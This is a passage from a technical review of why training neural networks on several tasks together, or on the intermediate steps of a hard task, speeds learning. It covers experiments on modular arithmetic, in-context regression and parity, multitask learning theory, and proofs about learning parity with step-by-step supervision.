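NADD also gained from training with PROD, but ADD and NADD did not help each other, even though each adds up numbers and takes a remainder. Both and colleagues conclude that tasks help each other when they share simpler building blocks, and that a superficial resemblance is not enough. Their successful pairs usually combine an easy operation with a hard one.

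The difference between prime and non-prime moduli suggests that one of these building blocks might be the remainder of each input after division by a smaller factor of the modulus. When the modulus is 20, knowing whether the inputs are odd or even helps with both addition and multiplication. For example, 12 + 8 and 4 × 5 both give 0, which is even, as expected when adding two even numbers or multiplying by an even one. When the modulus is 19, both give 1, which is odd, so knowing whether the inputs are odd or even is much less useful. When the modulus is 45, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 help in the same way.

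To test whether the properties of numbers matter, Both and colleagues shuffled the answers in the addition table for modulus 26, keeping only the rule that $A + B$ and $B + A$ have the same answer. A network trained on the shuffled table alone needed nearly as many parameters as one trained on real addition. Joint training with MAX and MED, which had greatly helped with real addition, hurt performance on the shuffled sums, where the networks reached only about 20%. MAX and MED thus seem to help because the network learns something about numbers from them that it can use for real addition.

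That experiment also points to a possible weakness in how the study measures size. Accuracy on the shuffled sums was about 20%, but the main text at one point gives 60%, which may be an average over all the operations in the mixture. A network that gets all of PROD right but only 60% of ADD has an average accuracy of 80%, so it would appear to have learned both. If the main comparisons use such averages, they overstate the benefit of joint training for the harder operation.

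A simpler experiment avoids the problem by testing every network on the same 100 additions. The training data came from 900 other groups of three numbers. Networks that learned the maximum, median and sum of each group scored 100%, against about 50% for networks that learned only the sums. The joint networks had three times as many training examples. But when Both and colleagues cut the mixture to 900 examples, only 300 of them additions, a network trained on it could still reach 50% accuracy at about a tenth of the size needed with 900 additions alone. Joint training therefore does help with addition, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

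### How the networks represent numbers

A network represents each number symbol as a list of values, and Both and colleagues compared these lists to see which numbers it represents similarly. After training on PROD, either alone or together with ADD, odd and even numbers formed separate groups, and the numbers lay roughly in order. Training on ADD alone produced little visible structure, and training on ADD and NADD together produced less structure than training on NADD alone.

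The groups matched the divisors of the modulus. With modulus 45, the numbers clustered by their remainders when divided by 3 and 5, while modulus 43, which is prime, produced no clear clusters. This fits the finding that PROD helps ADD only when the modulus is not prime.

The order of events during training is also consistent with this explanation. In a network trained on MAX, MED and ADD, accuracy rose first on MAX, then on MED and last on ADD. The network's representations of the numbers became organised before accuracy on ADD began to rise. Joint training took half as many steps as training on ADD alone, which went through long loss plateaus.

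These observations could still be a side effect of successful learning, so Both and colleagues tried to transfer the structure. They trained a network on ADD and PROD together and then gradually removed PROD. Accuracy on ADD rose above 95%, while a network of the same size trained only on ADD stayed at about 15%. In another experiment, a network first learned MAX and MED and then moved to ADD, without ever seeing an expression that combined them. It learned ADD almost at once and forgot the other two operations. This worked in networks seven times smaller than those needed to learn ADD alone.

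The transfer experiments show that earlier training on easy operations causes the later success. They are weaker evidence that the number representations are responsible, because the network kept all its parameters, including those that process nested expressions and write out the steps. The shuffled addition table is better evidence for this, since it preserved the form of the task and removed only the relations between numbers.

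Joint training also helped outside arithmetic. In another experiment, Both and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of six items, arranged in two groups of three. Each permutation reorders the items within their groups, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 of them. The partner tasks were to combine the permutations for one group only. The paper reports that these tasks reduced the network size needed for the full task by a factor of five to six. But one of its supplementary comparisons gives 1,100 parameters for joint training and 1,900 for single-task training at 90% accuracy, a factor of only 1.7. The reported benefit is therefore consistent in direction but not in size. The partner tasks are also parts of the full task, so training on them comes close to teaching its steps separately.

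### A geometry task that needs a partner

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* describes another task that fails when trained alone. A small six-layer transformer is trained on 5,075 real cities, identified only by arbitrary code numbers, and never receives their coordinates. Each of its seven tasks is to work out a geometric fact, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether one city lies inside a shape drawn around others.

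When trained on one task alone, the network failed to learn whether a line between two cities crosses a line between two others. It stayed near chance, and its loss remained high. It learned the task when trained on it with any one of the other six, and also when trained on all seven together. Every run used 42 million training rows, so the crossing task had half as many rows in a pair and a seventh as many in the full mixture.

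This resembles the parity result, but the partner tasks could help in a different way. A distance or an angle contains information about the cities' locations, which the crossing task depends on. The labels of one task could therefore act as additional evidence for another, as in Caruana's experiments.

Lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The crossing data had a million distinct examples with four cities each, so an average city appeared in nearly 800 of them. A network that only lacked the information to generalise might still have fitted its training examples, but this network's training loss was high, which points to a failure of gradient descent. The paper suggests that the other tasks first teach the network where the cities are, and that it can then learn to detect crossings.

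### Fewer training steps and smaller networks

Kim and colleagues measured training steps, while Both and colleagues measured model size. Joint training could reduce the number of steps needed and still not help a small network with a task it is too small to solve.

For addition, however, these two kinds of difficulty are hard to separate. Networks seven times smaller than the apparent minimum learned ADD after starting with MAX and MED, so they were large enough to hold a solution. The apparent minimum is therefore only the smallest size at which ordinary training on ADD alone finds a solution. Joint training seems to have made the solution easier to find in both studies.

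The rule for stopping training can also make a slow task look like one that needs a larger network. In their additional experiments with ordinary transformers, Both and colleagues stopped a run when the loss had hardly changed over ten checks in a row, which could happen during a plateau. When they dropped the rule and trained on groups of three numbers for 50,000 steps, the networks eventually learned addition without the other tasks. This reduced the difference from joint training, but the networks still needed significantly more parameters.

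The studies' results differ more on which partner tasks help. Two-bit parity took 26,500 steps on average across its five possible partners, one of which was three-bit parity. If that average includes every run, no pair can have averaged more than 132,500 steps. A network couldn't learn either parity task alone in a million steps, so in that case the two must have helped each other. ADD and NADD, also two hard tasks of a similar kind, did not help each other in this way.

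Almost any partner task helped in the first study, but only certain partners helped in the ListOps study. This may be because every task in the first study, even tasks as different as parity and linear regression, requires the network to infer a rule from the preceding pairs. ListOps names the operation in the input, so its tasks share mainly the properties of numbers and the handling of nested expressions. This explanation is uncertain because nobody has tested both sets of tasks under the same conditions.

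Adding tasks can still hurt a network that is already learning well. In Meng and colleagues' integer experiments, which kept the number of training steps fixed, accuracy on addition fell by more than half when the number of tasks rose from 8 to 16. With 8 tasks, the network was already well past any plateau on addition, so adding more could do little to shorten the plateau and reduced the practice addition received. Kim and colleagues' tasks needed little further practice after their plateaus, so they were much less vulnerable to this reduction.

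## Why shared structure can speed up learning

Joint training can help because examples from one task also help the network learn features that other tasks use, so each task needs fewer examples of its own. This statistical benefit disappears when every task has unlimited data. Joint training can also make a solution easier for gradient descent to find, however much data there is. This second benefit must explain the parity results of Kim and colleagues, because their networks never ran short of data.

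Researchers have studied the statistical benefit mathematically since the 1990s. The evidence on optimisation is newer and comes mainly from a few experiments on small networks and an analysis of an even simpler network.

### Sharing the cost of learning features

The usual mathematical model splits each task into two steps. A representation $h$, which all the tasks share, turns the input $x$ into a short list of features. A simpler function $f_k$, specific to task $k$, then turns the features into an answer, $f_k(h(x))$.

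Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how many examples each task needs when a network learns $t$ tasks together. Apart from constant factors, the number is

$$n \approx a + \frac{b}{t},$$

where $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how hard it is to find them. The tasks divide the cost $b$ among themselves but each must still pay $a$. Baxter proved this as an upper limit on the examples needed, and for features with yes-or-no values also proved a lower limit of the same form.

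Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers and every task depends on the same five weighted sums of them. These sums are the shared features. They have 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 weights in total, and each task adds five more. The number of weights is a rough guide to the number of examples needed, so $a$ is about 5 and $b$ is about 5,000. A network that learns only one task can fit 1,000 weights directly, without learning the shared features.

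| Tasks learned together | Examples needed per task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 505 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10 |

With fewer than about five tasks, learning the shared features takes as much data as it saves. These figures show how the amount of data needed changes with the number of tasks, but real networks could need many times more.

### What a new task gains

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed what happens when a model learns the features from $t$ training tasks, keeps them fixed, and then learns a new task. With $n$ examples of each training task and $m$ of the new one, the error on the new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

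$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}.$$

Here $C(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the possible representations, $C(\mathcal{F})$ measures the complexity of the task-specific functions, and $\nu$ measures the diversity of the training tasks. The left-hand term comes from errors in the learned features and shrinks as the training tasks supply more data. The right-hand term comes from learning the new task once the features are known. In the example above, that term depends on 5 weights instead of 1,000, so the new task needs about 200 times fewer examples than it would if learned alone.

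An earlier paper, *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), was less encouraging about how much extra examples of old tasks help with new ones. It assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. With $t$ training tasks and $n$ examples of each, its upper bound on the error from learning the features typically falls as $1/\sqrt{nt}$ for the training tasks, so more tasks and more examples both help. For new tasks, the bound falls only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, because a few tasks may represent the population poorly however many examples each has.

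Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the training tasks together cover everything a new task could need, and that the inputs have the same distribution in every task. Their theorem for yes-or-no tasks with linear features also requires each training task to have at least as many examples as the input has dimensions, up to a constant. In the example, that means 1,000 or more, which is about what a task needs when learned alone. So this theorem shows that the new task needs fewer examples, while the results of Baxter and of Maurer and colleagues are the ones that show this for the training tasks.

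Super-NaturalInstructions looks more like the case that Maurer and colleagues describe. Scores on new tasks kept rising as the number of training tasks grew, but stopped rising beyond about 64 examples per task. This is only a resemblance, because neither paper's assumptions fit a pre-trained language model that is given its new task as an instruction.

### Many tasks can still have little diversity

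The condition on diversity compares two losses. Take any wrong representation $h'$ and let each task choose its best function for it. Let $\bar d(h')$ be the extra loss this causes on the training tasks, on average, and $d(h')$ the extra loss on the worst new task. The training tasks are diverse to degree $\nu$ if, for every possible $h'$,

$$d(h') \le \frac{\bar d(h')}{\nu} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance. A low $\nu$ means that a representation can look nearly perfect on the training tasks and still fail on a new one.

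For linear tasks, $\nu$ depends on how evenly the tasks use the features. Suppose there are two features and two training tasks, and write each task as its pair of weights. The tasks (1, 0) and (0, 1) each use one feature fully. To find $\nu$, Tripuraneni and colleagues average the tasks' squared weights in every direction and take the smallest value, which is 0.5 here. The tasks (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) both rely almost entirely on the first feature, and the smallest value is only 0.01. The error from the features is proportional to $1/\nu$ and falls with the square root of the amount of data, so the second pair needs

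$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^2 = 2{,}500$$

times as much data for the same guarantee. Adding a thousand more tasks of these two kinds, half of each, would leave $\nu$ at 0.01. And if no training task used the second feature at all, $\nu$ would be zero and no amount of data would help with a new task that needed it.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves something similar for a one-layer transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its input. Each task is a direction in space, and with very long inputs the network solves every task that combines its training directions, including combinations that never occurred in training. If new tasks tilt away from the training directions by an angle $\theta$, the error is proportional to $\sin^2\theta$. A tilt of 30° gives a quarter of the error of always answering zero. A small GPT-2 network trained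 from scratch showed the same pattern in experiments.

The paper uses this to explain the diversity threshold that Goddard and colleagues found, but the explanation seems incomplete. They trained on tasks from a cap of a sphere, and even a tiny cap contains directions that span the whole space. By this criterion, a narrow cap should have been enough, but their networks needed one that reached about 120° from the pole.

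### Do these limits prove an advantage?

All the formulas above give upper limits on error or on the amount of data needed. A smaller upper limit for joint training than for single-task training suggests an advantage but doesn't prove one, because the true error of single-task training might be far below its limit. The constants are also very large, such as the factor of 4,096 in one theorem by Tripuraneni and colleagues.

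Maurer and colleagues close this gap for one kind of task. The inputs are points spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each task is to say on which side of a hidden plane a point lies. For this they use a lower limit on the error of single-task training, which holds for any learning method that treats all directions alike. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the method will, with 95% probability, misclassify at least

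$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{\frac{900}{1000}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{1000}}\right) \approx 28\%$$

of new points, where guessing would misclassify half. If the hidden planes of all the tasks depend on the same few directions, enough tasks let joint training do better.

However, the proof shows an advantage for joint training only when each task has a lot of data. With five shared directions and unlimited tasks, each task needs more than about 3,000 examples before the error guaranteed for joint training falls below the lower limit for single-task training, even at that limit's highest possible value of about 32%. The inputs must also have many more dimensions than each task has examples, or single-task training would do well too. Maurer and colleagues report that simulations agree well with their theory. They add that joint training isn't worth the effort when the inputs vary in only about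 as many dimensions as there are shared features, because learning the features then removes almost no dimensions.

More recently, Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, derived exact errors instead of limits for large linear models whose correct weights are a common part plus a part specific to each task. Training pulls each task's weights towards the average over all tasks. They proved that this is equivalent to training with extra regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The strength of the penalty depends on how similar the tasks are.

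Regularisation helps because data is limited, so this benefit is also statistical. None of these results describes how long training takes, which is the whole difficulty for parity. Maurer and colleagues explicitly set aside how to find the best solution and analyse it as if it were already found. Baxter mentions running time as a separate line of research.

### What a network has learned on the plateau

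To find the cause of the speed-up, Kim and colleagues studied what the network does before its loss falls. Its answers are already better than random guesses while the loss is flat, so it has learned something by then.

They compared these answers with the best possible answers that ignore the specific rule behind a sequence. For a kind of task $\mathcal{F}$, the best such answer to an input $x$ is the average over all the rules of that kind,

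$$g^*_{\mathcal{F}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{F}}[f(x)].$$

Suppose the hidden weights in linear regression average −0.5. If the ten inputs add up to 4, the best prediction from that average alone is −0.5 × 4 = −2, regardless of the earlier pairs in the sequence.

In one experiment, the network trained on linear regression with weights averaging −0.5 and on quadratic regression with weights averaging 0.5. The best answer based on average weights therefore differed between the tasks, and on the plateau the network's output closely matched the right one for each. Both tasks have the same distribution of inputs, so the network must have used the earlier pairs to recognise the type of task, though it didn't use them to work out the particular weights.

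The same idea explains why the network's accuracy on two-bit parity is about 55% during the plateau. If five of the ten inputs are −1, then 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain exactly one −1 and have a product of −1. A network that has not learned which pair matters can therefore answer −1 and be right 56% of the time. The same calculation averaged over all possible inputs gives 55.5%.

The network thus gets stuck on inferring a particular rule from the pairs, a step that all six tasks require. Kim and colleagues propose that each task has a shared part and a part specific to that task, that the shared part causes the plateau, and that training on several tasks makes the shared part easier to learn.

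### Moving a network from one task to another

If tasks share the part that causes the plateau, a network that has learned that part on one task should need less time on the next. Kim and colleagues trained networks on single tasks, saved each one as it left its plateau, and then trained it on a different task. The saved networks came from linear, quadratic and sparse linear regression. None came from parity, because no network trained on parity alone left the plateau.

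The saved networks had much shorter plateaus on their new tasks, including the two parity tasks. In a test with words, networks that had first learned WordLength or two-word WordSelection also left the plateau sooner on four-word WordSelection.

The size of the effect is less certain for regression because the single-task plateau times varied between experiments. Kim and colleagues measured the reduction against the long plateau times from their main comparison. For linear regression, the baseline would be only about half as long if they had used the saved network's own plateau time. The parity results don't have this problem. The effect on the time to finish learning a task was also less consistent than the effect on the plateau.

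Any trained network might simply be a better starting point than a random one. Kim and colleagues designed a check that is useful here, although they meant it to answer a different question. Other researchers had linked the end of the plateau to the formation of an induction head, a mechanism inside a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and predicts whatever followed it. For example, after "Ada Lovelace wrote … Ada", it predicts "Lovelace".

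To test whether this mechanism is the shared part, they trained networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves. Each sequence lists key-value pairs and then repeats one of the keys, and the network must give that key's value. Each of the 1,024 keys has four possible values, and they chose one at random for each sequence so that the network has to look up the answer instead of memorising it.

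The networks left the plateau on retrieval after 50,000 steps with ordinary numbers and 105,000 steps with inputs of 1 and −1. Moving them to the regression and parity tasks did not significantly shorten the plateaus there. The shared part must therefore be more than an induction head, and Kim and colleagues are unsure whether an induction head helps with these tasks. The result is also evidence against the idea that any previous training would shorten the plateaus, since the retrieval networks had trained for longer than the regression ones and barely benefited.

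Nobody has identified the shared part more precisely. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is some kind of algorithm for finding a rule from examples. This suggestion fits the behaviour on the plateau but does little more than describe it.

### Does a mixture make the shared part easier?

Transfer between tasks shows that they share structure, but not that training on them together makes that structure easier to learn than training on the quickest task alone. If the network learned the shared structure from the quickest task at its usual speed, and then used it for the others, all the tasks would leave the plateau at about the time the quickest task does when trained alone.

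Kim and colleagues' main comparison suggests a larger benefit than that. In joint training, all six tasks left the plateau within about a third of the time the quickest task took when trained alone. But in their test with uneven shares, the tasks left the plateau at about the time the quickest took alone, so the quickest task could account for almost the whole effect.

More direct evidence comes from a toy model with no sequences and no in-context learning. A fixed layer computes ten hidden features from 150 input numbers, and each of the model's 15 outputs is a different weighted combination of those features. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units must learn to reproduce the outputs. The weights for each output are drawn around a different centre in the multi-task version and around the same centre in the single-task version. The network had a much shorter plateau in the multi-task version,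 and results were similar with other network sizes and numbers of outputs.

The toy model shows that the effect can occur without a transformer or a rule hidden in the input. The diversity condition may offer a simple explanation. In the single-task version, more than half of the signal in the outputs lies along one direction, a particular combination of the ten features, and the other directions get little. In the multi-task version, the signal is spread over all directions. When diversity is low, the outputs give only weak evidence about some of the features, which increases the need for data and could also slow gradient descent. Kim and colleagues don't test this, but they could by keeping the number of centres fixed and varying how far apart they are.

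The division into shared and separate parts also allows for exceptions. Joint training with Regbench shortened the plateau for quadratic regression, but Regbench itself did not become easier to learn. This could be because most of Regbench's difficulty lies in the part it doesn't share with other tasks. Without an independent way to identify the parts, however, almost any pattern of results could fit this explanation.

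### An analysis of two overlapping tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* derives a speed-up mathematically in a network simple enough to analyse. The network is a single layer of linear attention, which is transformer attention without its usual non-linear step. The task is linear regression, where each answer is $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise and the hidden weights $w$ change from sequence to sequence.

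From the $n$ pairs in its input, the network computes $c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which approaches $w$ as the number of pairs grows. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat y = v\, x^\top Q K^\top c,$$

where the number $v$ and the matrices $Q$ and $K$ are the parameters. To predict well, the network has to pass $c$ through unchanged in every direction that the tasks use. With a suitable starting point, $Q$ and $K$ have the same strength $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and the network has learned that direction once $v\lambda_i^2 = 1$.

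Let $\sigma_i$ be the variance of the hidden weights in direction $i$, which says how much the tasks use it. With time in units of one divided by the learning rate, the parameters change at the rates

$$\dot\lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v \lambda_i\,(1 - v\lambda_i^2), \qquad \dot v = \sum_i \sigma_i \lambda_i^2\,(1 - v\lambda_i^2).$$

All the parameters start at a very small value, set by $\alpha$. Each direction's growth rate is a product of small numbers, so the parameters barely change at first. This period is the plateau. $v$ is a factor in every direction's rate, so when a direction that the tasks use heavily grows sooner and raises $v$, all the others speed up.

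In the joint setting, half of the sequences come from each of two tasks. The tasks' hidden weights use $q$ directions in total, of which $s$ are common to both. If $q = 10$ and $s = 6$, each task uses eight directions, six of them shared. The paper scales each task's total variance to 1, which gives 0.125 per direction. A shared direction still has a variance of 0.125 in the mixture, while a direction used by only one task has half that, 0.0625.

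Early in training, the shared directions therefore grow at twice the rate of the others, and the strengths follow

$$\lambda_{\text{own}} \approx \sqrt{\alpha\,\lambda_{\text{shared}}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.005$, the shared directions reach their final strength of about 0.74 when the others have reached only 0.06. But $v$ is large by then, so the remaining directions finish soon after.

The paper compares this with a single distribution of tasks that uses all ten directions equally. For small $\alpha$, the ratio of the two plateau times is about

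$$\frac{\text{joint}}{\text{single}} \approx \frac{1 + \kappa}{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s}{q}.$$

With six shared directions out of ten, $\kappa = 0.6$ and the ratio is $1.6/1.775 \approx 0.90$, a saving of 10%. (The paper's main text defines the overlap as $\kappa = 2s/(s+q)$, the shared fraction of each task's own directions. That would give 0.75 and a ratio of 0.94, but the derivation in its appendix uses $s/q$, and only this agrees with its formulas for the two times.)

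The saving over all of training is smaller because the later stages also take time. For this example, with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\alpha = 0.005$, the paper's full formulas give about 637,000 steps for the single distribution and 607,000 for the mixture, a saving of 5%.

### How much of the speed-up this explains

In the analysis, sharing directions shortens the plateau by at most about 17%, when roughly one direction in six is shared. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, joint training on six tasks shortened the plateaus of the regression tasks by 80% or more. Even if some of the single-task times were unusually long, the effect in the analysis is much too small to be the main cause of that speedup.

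The derivation also assumes a form for the solution, called an ansatz, rather than proving it. It assumes the square-root relation holds until the shared directions have been learned, and it approximates their final approach with a simple cubic curve. This is a minor weakness, since the paper's simulations of the equations agree well with the approximate times.

The choice of baseline matters more. Kim and colleagues compared joint training with training on one of the same tasks alone, whereas the baseline here is a single distribution that covers the directions of both tasks. The paper's formula for a single distribution can also give the time needed to learn one of the original tasks, which uses only eight directions.

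| Training data | Variance in each direction | Plateau time, multiplied by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two tasks alone | 0.125 in eight directions | $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ |
| Both tasks together | 0.125 in six, 0.0625 in four | $16/(\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{6}) \approx 2.85$ |
| One distribution over all ten directions | 0.1 in ten directions | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ |

Joint training takes slightly longer than training on one task alone. The same is true for any partial overlap, because $(q+s)/(\sqrt q + \sqrt s)$ is then larger than $\sqrt{(q+s)/2}$. Learning both tasks together is still much quicker than learning them one after the other from scratch. But the analysis doesn't reproduce the surprising part of Kim and colleagues' result, which was that each task left its plateau sooner when trained jointly than when trained alone.

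The speed-up also doesn't depend on having two tasks. The rates above depend on the tasks only through the variances $\sigma_i$, so a model trained on a single distribution with a variance of 0.125 in six directions and 0.0625 in the other four would learn at exactly the same pace as one trained on the mixture. Learning is faster because some directions are used more than others, and mixing two overlapping tasks is only one way to produce this.

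Kim and colleagues' sparse regression task uses three inputs chosen at random for each sequence, so over many sequences it uses all ten directions equally, as ordinary linear regression does. A mixture of the two has no favoured directions, so this analysis predicts that the overlap should save no time. Researchers could test this by training on that pair alone. If they found a large speed-up, it would have to have another cause.

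The network in the toy model learned faster when the signal was spread evenly over the features, while linear attention learns faster when the signal is uneven. The two networks differ enough that both results can be right, but "shared structure" can't mean the same thing in each.

The order of learning is better supported than the size of the saving. In one of the paper's experiments, a one-layer linear attention network was trained on two tasks that shared 4 of 12 directions. Its error fell first in the shared directions, then rapidly in the rest. In another, a GPT-2 network was trained on ordinary linear regression mixed with a version that used only five of the ten inputs. Its error fell first on the smaller task and shortly afterwards on the full task. But the smaller task has fewer weights to infer, so the network might have learned it first even if the two tasks had nothing in common.

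The analysis can't explain why a network fails to learn parity when trained on it alone. A linear attention layer of this kind always gives an answer proportional to the new input, and no such answer can reproduce the product of two inputs, as parity requires.

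## Training on the intermediate steps of a hard task

The partner tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave the network no information about which bits matter in a parity. An added task can supply that information if it is a step in computing the answer. Intermediate supervision means training a network on the correct results of such steps as well as on the answer. For parity, researchers have proved that it can reduce the number of training updates from exponential to polynomial in the length of the input. An exponential number doubles with every few added bits, while a polynomial one grows like a fixed power of the length, such as its square.

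### Why parity gives gradient descent so little to work with

If each bit is 1 or −1, a parity is the product of the relevant bits. Suppose the hidden rule is $y = x_1 x_2$ and a third bit, $x_3$, doesn't matter. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, with all weights starting at zero. If the loss is half the squared error, the initial slope of the loss with respect to $w_j$ is minus the average of $y\,x_j$.

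| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | $y\,x_1$ | $y\,x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of $y\,x_3$ is also 0, because $y$ doesn't depend on $x_3$. All three slopes are therefore zero, so they don't distinguish the relevant bits from the irrelevant one. Only a model with a term for the product $x_1x_2$ would get a signal. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the answer.

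A neural network is non-linear, so its output contains small amounts of many such products, and its gradient does depend slightly on the hidden subset. For each parameter, this dependence is the correlation between the answer $y_S$ for subset $S$ and a function $g$, which describes how the parameter affects the output. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated with one another, so $g$ can't correlate strongly with many of them. If there are $N$ possible subsets, then

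$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[y_S\, g]\big)^2 \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{N}.$$

There are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, so the signal is typically less than a billionth of the size of $g$. A batch would need about $10^{18}$ examples for the random variation between batches to be that small.

### The hardness result and its exceptions

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, use this argument to show that training on answers alone fails. The result holds under these conditions:

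- The $d$ input bits are random, and the hidden subset is a random half of them.
- The model is differentiable, and the size of its gradients grows no faster than a polynomial in $d$.
- Training uses the gradient of the average loss over all inputs, not over a few examples.
- Each gradient contains a tiny error, of order $e^{-d/3}$.

After any polynomial number of updates, the model is then almost certain to beat chance by no more than an exponentially small margin. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that this holds for certain worst-case errors, not for every error of that size. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the six-task experiments.) They also prove a much weaker version for a limited training set. With about $d^{15}$ examples, for instance, it rules out success only within roughly $d$ updates.

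Gaussian elimination can learn parity in only about $d^3$ operations by treating each example as an equation about the subset. It works because it combines individual examples, whereas a gradient averages over them.

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that a network trained by gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parity. They chose the initial parameters so that training imitates that algorithm. These parameters don't depend on the hidden subset, but they are very different from the random ones that developers normally use.

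Abbe and Sandon also show why this fails with large batches. If each gradient has random noise of size $\sigma$ and comes from $m$ examples, the final error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + C\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is the average squared correlation between two possible targets, which is tiny for parities. $J$ is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. As $m$ grows, the bracketed term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches 1/2. With $m = 1$, the bracketed term is at least 1, so the formula no longer rules out learning.

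Ordinary networks can also learn a parity if the subset is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network from scratch on parities of two to four bits, with inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits. In every setting, at least one of the four learning rates they tried led to success within 100,000 updates in at least a fifth of runs. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, so the signal is weak but usable. The number of updates grew roughly as $d$ to a power proportional to the subset's size, so larger subsets quickly become impractical.

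Almost all of these networks went through a long plateau and then improved suddenly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that training steadily strengthens the weights on the relevant bits while the error stays close to 50%. They also found evidence against the networks finding the answer by chance. A random search would be most likely to succeed early, but in a million runs they saw no success near the start.

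### Adding the partial results

Wies and colleagues make the task easier by splitting the subset into pairs. Take the eight-bit input 11011001 and suppose that the relevant bits are the second, third, fifth and eighth, which are 1, 0, 1 and 1. With 1 standing for odd and 0 for even, the steps are:

| Step | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 2 and 3, which are 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Bits 5 and 8, which are 1 and 1 | 0 |
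| 3 | The results of steps 1 and 2, which are 1 and 0 | 1 |

The network trains on the input followed by all three results, 1, 0, 1, instead of only the final 1. Each result is the parity of two earlier values. With 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, there are 31 such steps. The last step has the most earlier values to choose from, 94, which gives 4,371 possible pairs, compared with $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets of 32 bits.

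During training, the network predicts each step from the correct results of earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. In testing it must use its own results, so one mistake can cause errors in later steps. But the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn parity in this way with a polynomial number of updates and examples. They extended the proof to every task a computer can do in polynomial time. Any such task breaks down into simple logical operations, and the network trains on the result of each one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from answers alone. This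 separation is stronger than the one for parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn from answers alone.

They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base on parities of different lengths. With 32-bit inputs, the network learned nothing in more than two million updates when trained only on the final answers, but it learned the task easily when the training data included the partial results.

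Language models show a similar benefit on arithmetic. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which accuracy rose from about 35% to over 99% when the training data included written calculations.

### Transformers that write out their steps

Kim and Suzuki analysed a one-layer transformer that writes each partial result and then uses it in later steps. To compute the parity of two values, each 1 or −1, it averages them and applies a fixed function that turns 1 and −1 into 1, and 0 into −1. Equal values average to 1 or −1, and different values average to 0, so the output is always their product. The network only has to learn which two values to average.

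The label for each step makes this easy. If a step's result is $s = ab$, then $s\,a\,b$ is always 1, but with the wrong pair of values the product averages about zero. This signal shrinks only as $1/d^2$, not exponentially. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, a model can learn any parity of this kind in one large update.

Kim and Suzuki also proved a result for training without teacher forcing, where the network builds on its own earlier results. The network learns one level of pairs per update, so a subset of 32 bits takes five updates. This requires a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones produce useful results. The loss still compares every step with its correct result, so someone must supply those results.

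Their experiments used smaller updates and 100,000 examples of 64 bits each. The networks differed in their training. The results below are for subsets of 32 bits.

| Training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Loss on the final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Loss on every step, using the network's own earlier results | Learned some steps, but the final answer was no better than guessing |
| The same, with the filter | Learned the task in stages |
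| Loss on every step, with teacher forcing | Learned the task |

The first network also produced a chain of intermediate values before its answer, so producing these values was not enough without training on what they should be. The second network shows that training on the correct values may not be enough either, because errors in early steps spread to later ones.

### An early experiment with images

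The idea that hints about intermediate steps can help a model learn a task it otherwise fails is older than these proofs. Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in *Knowledge Matters*, made 64 × 64 pixel black-and-white images, each containing three Tetris-like shapes built from small squares. The task was to say whether all three were the same shape, though they could differ in size and orientation. Each shape sat in one of 64 blocks of the image.

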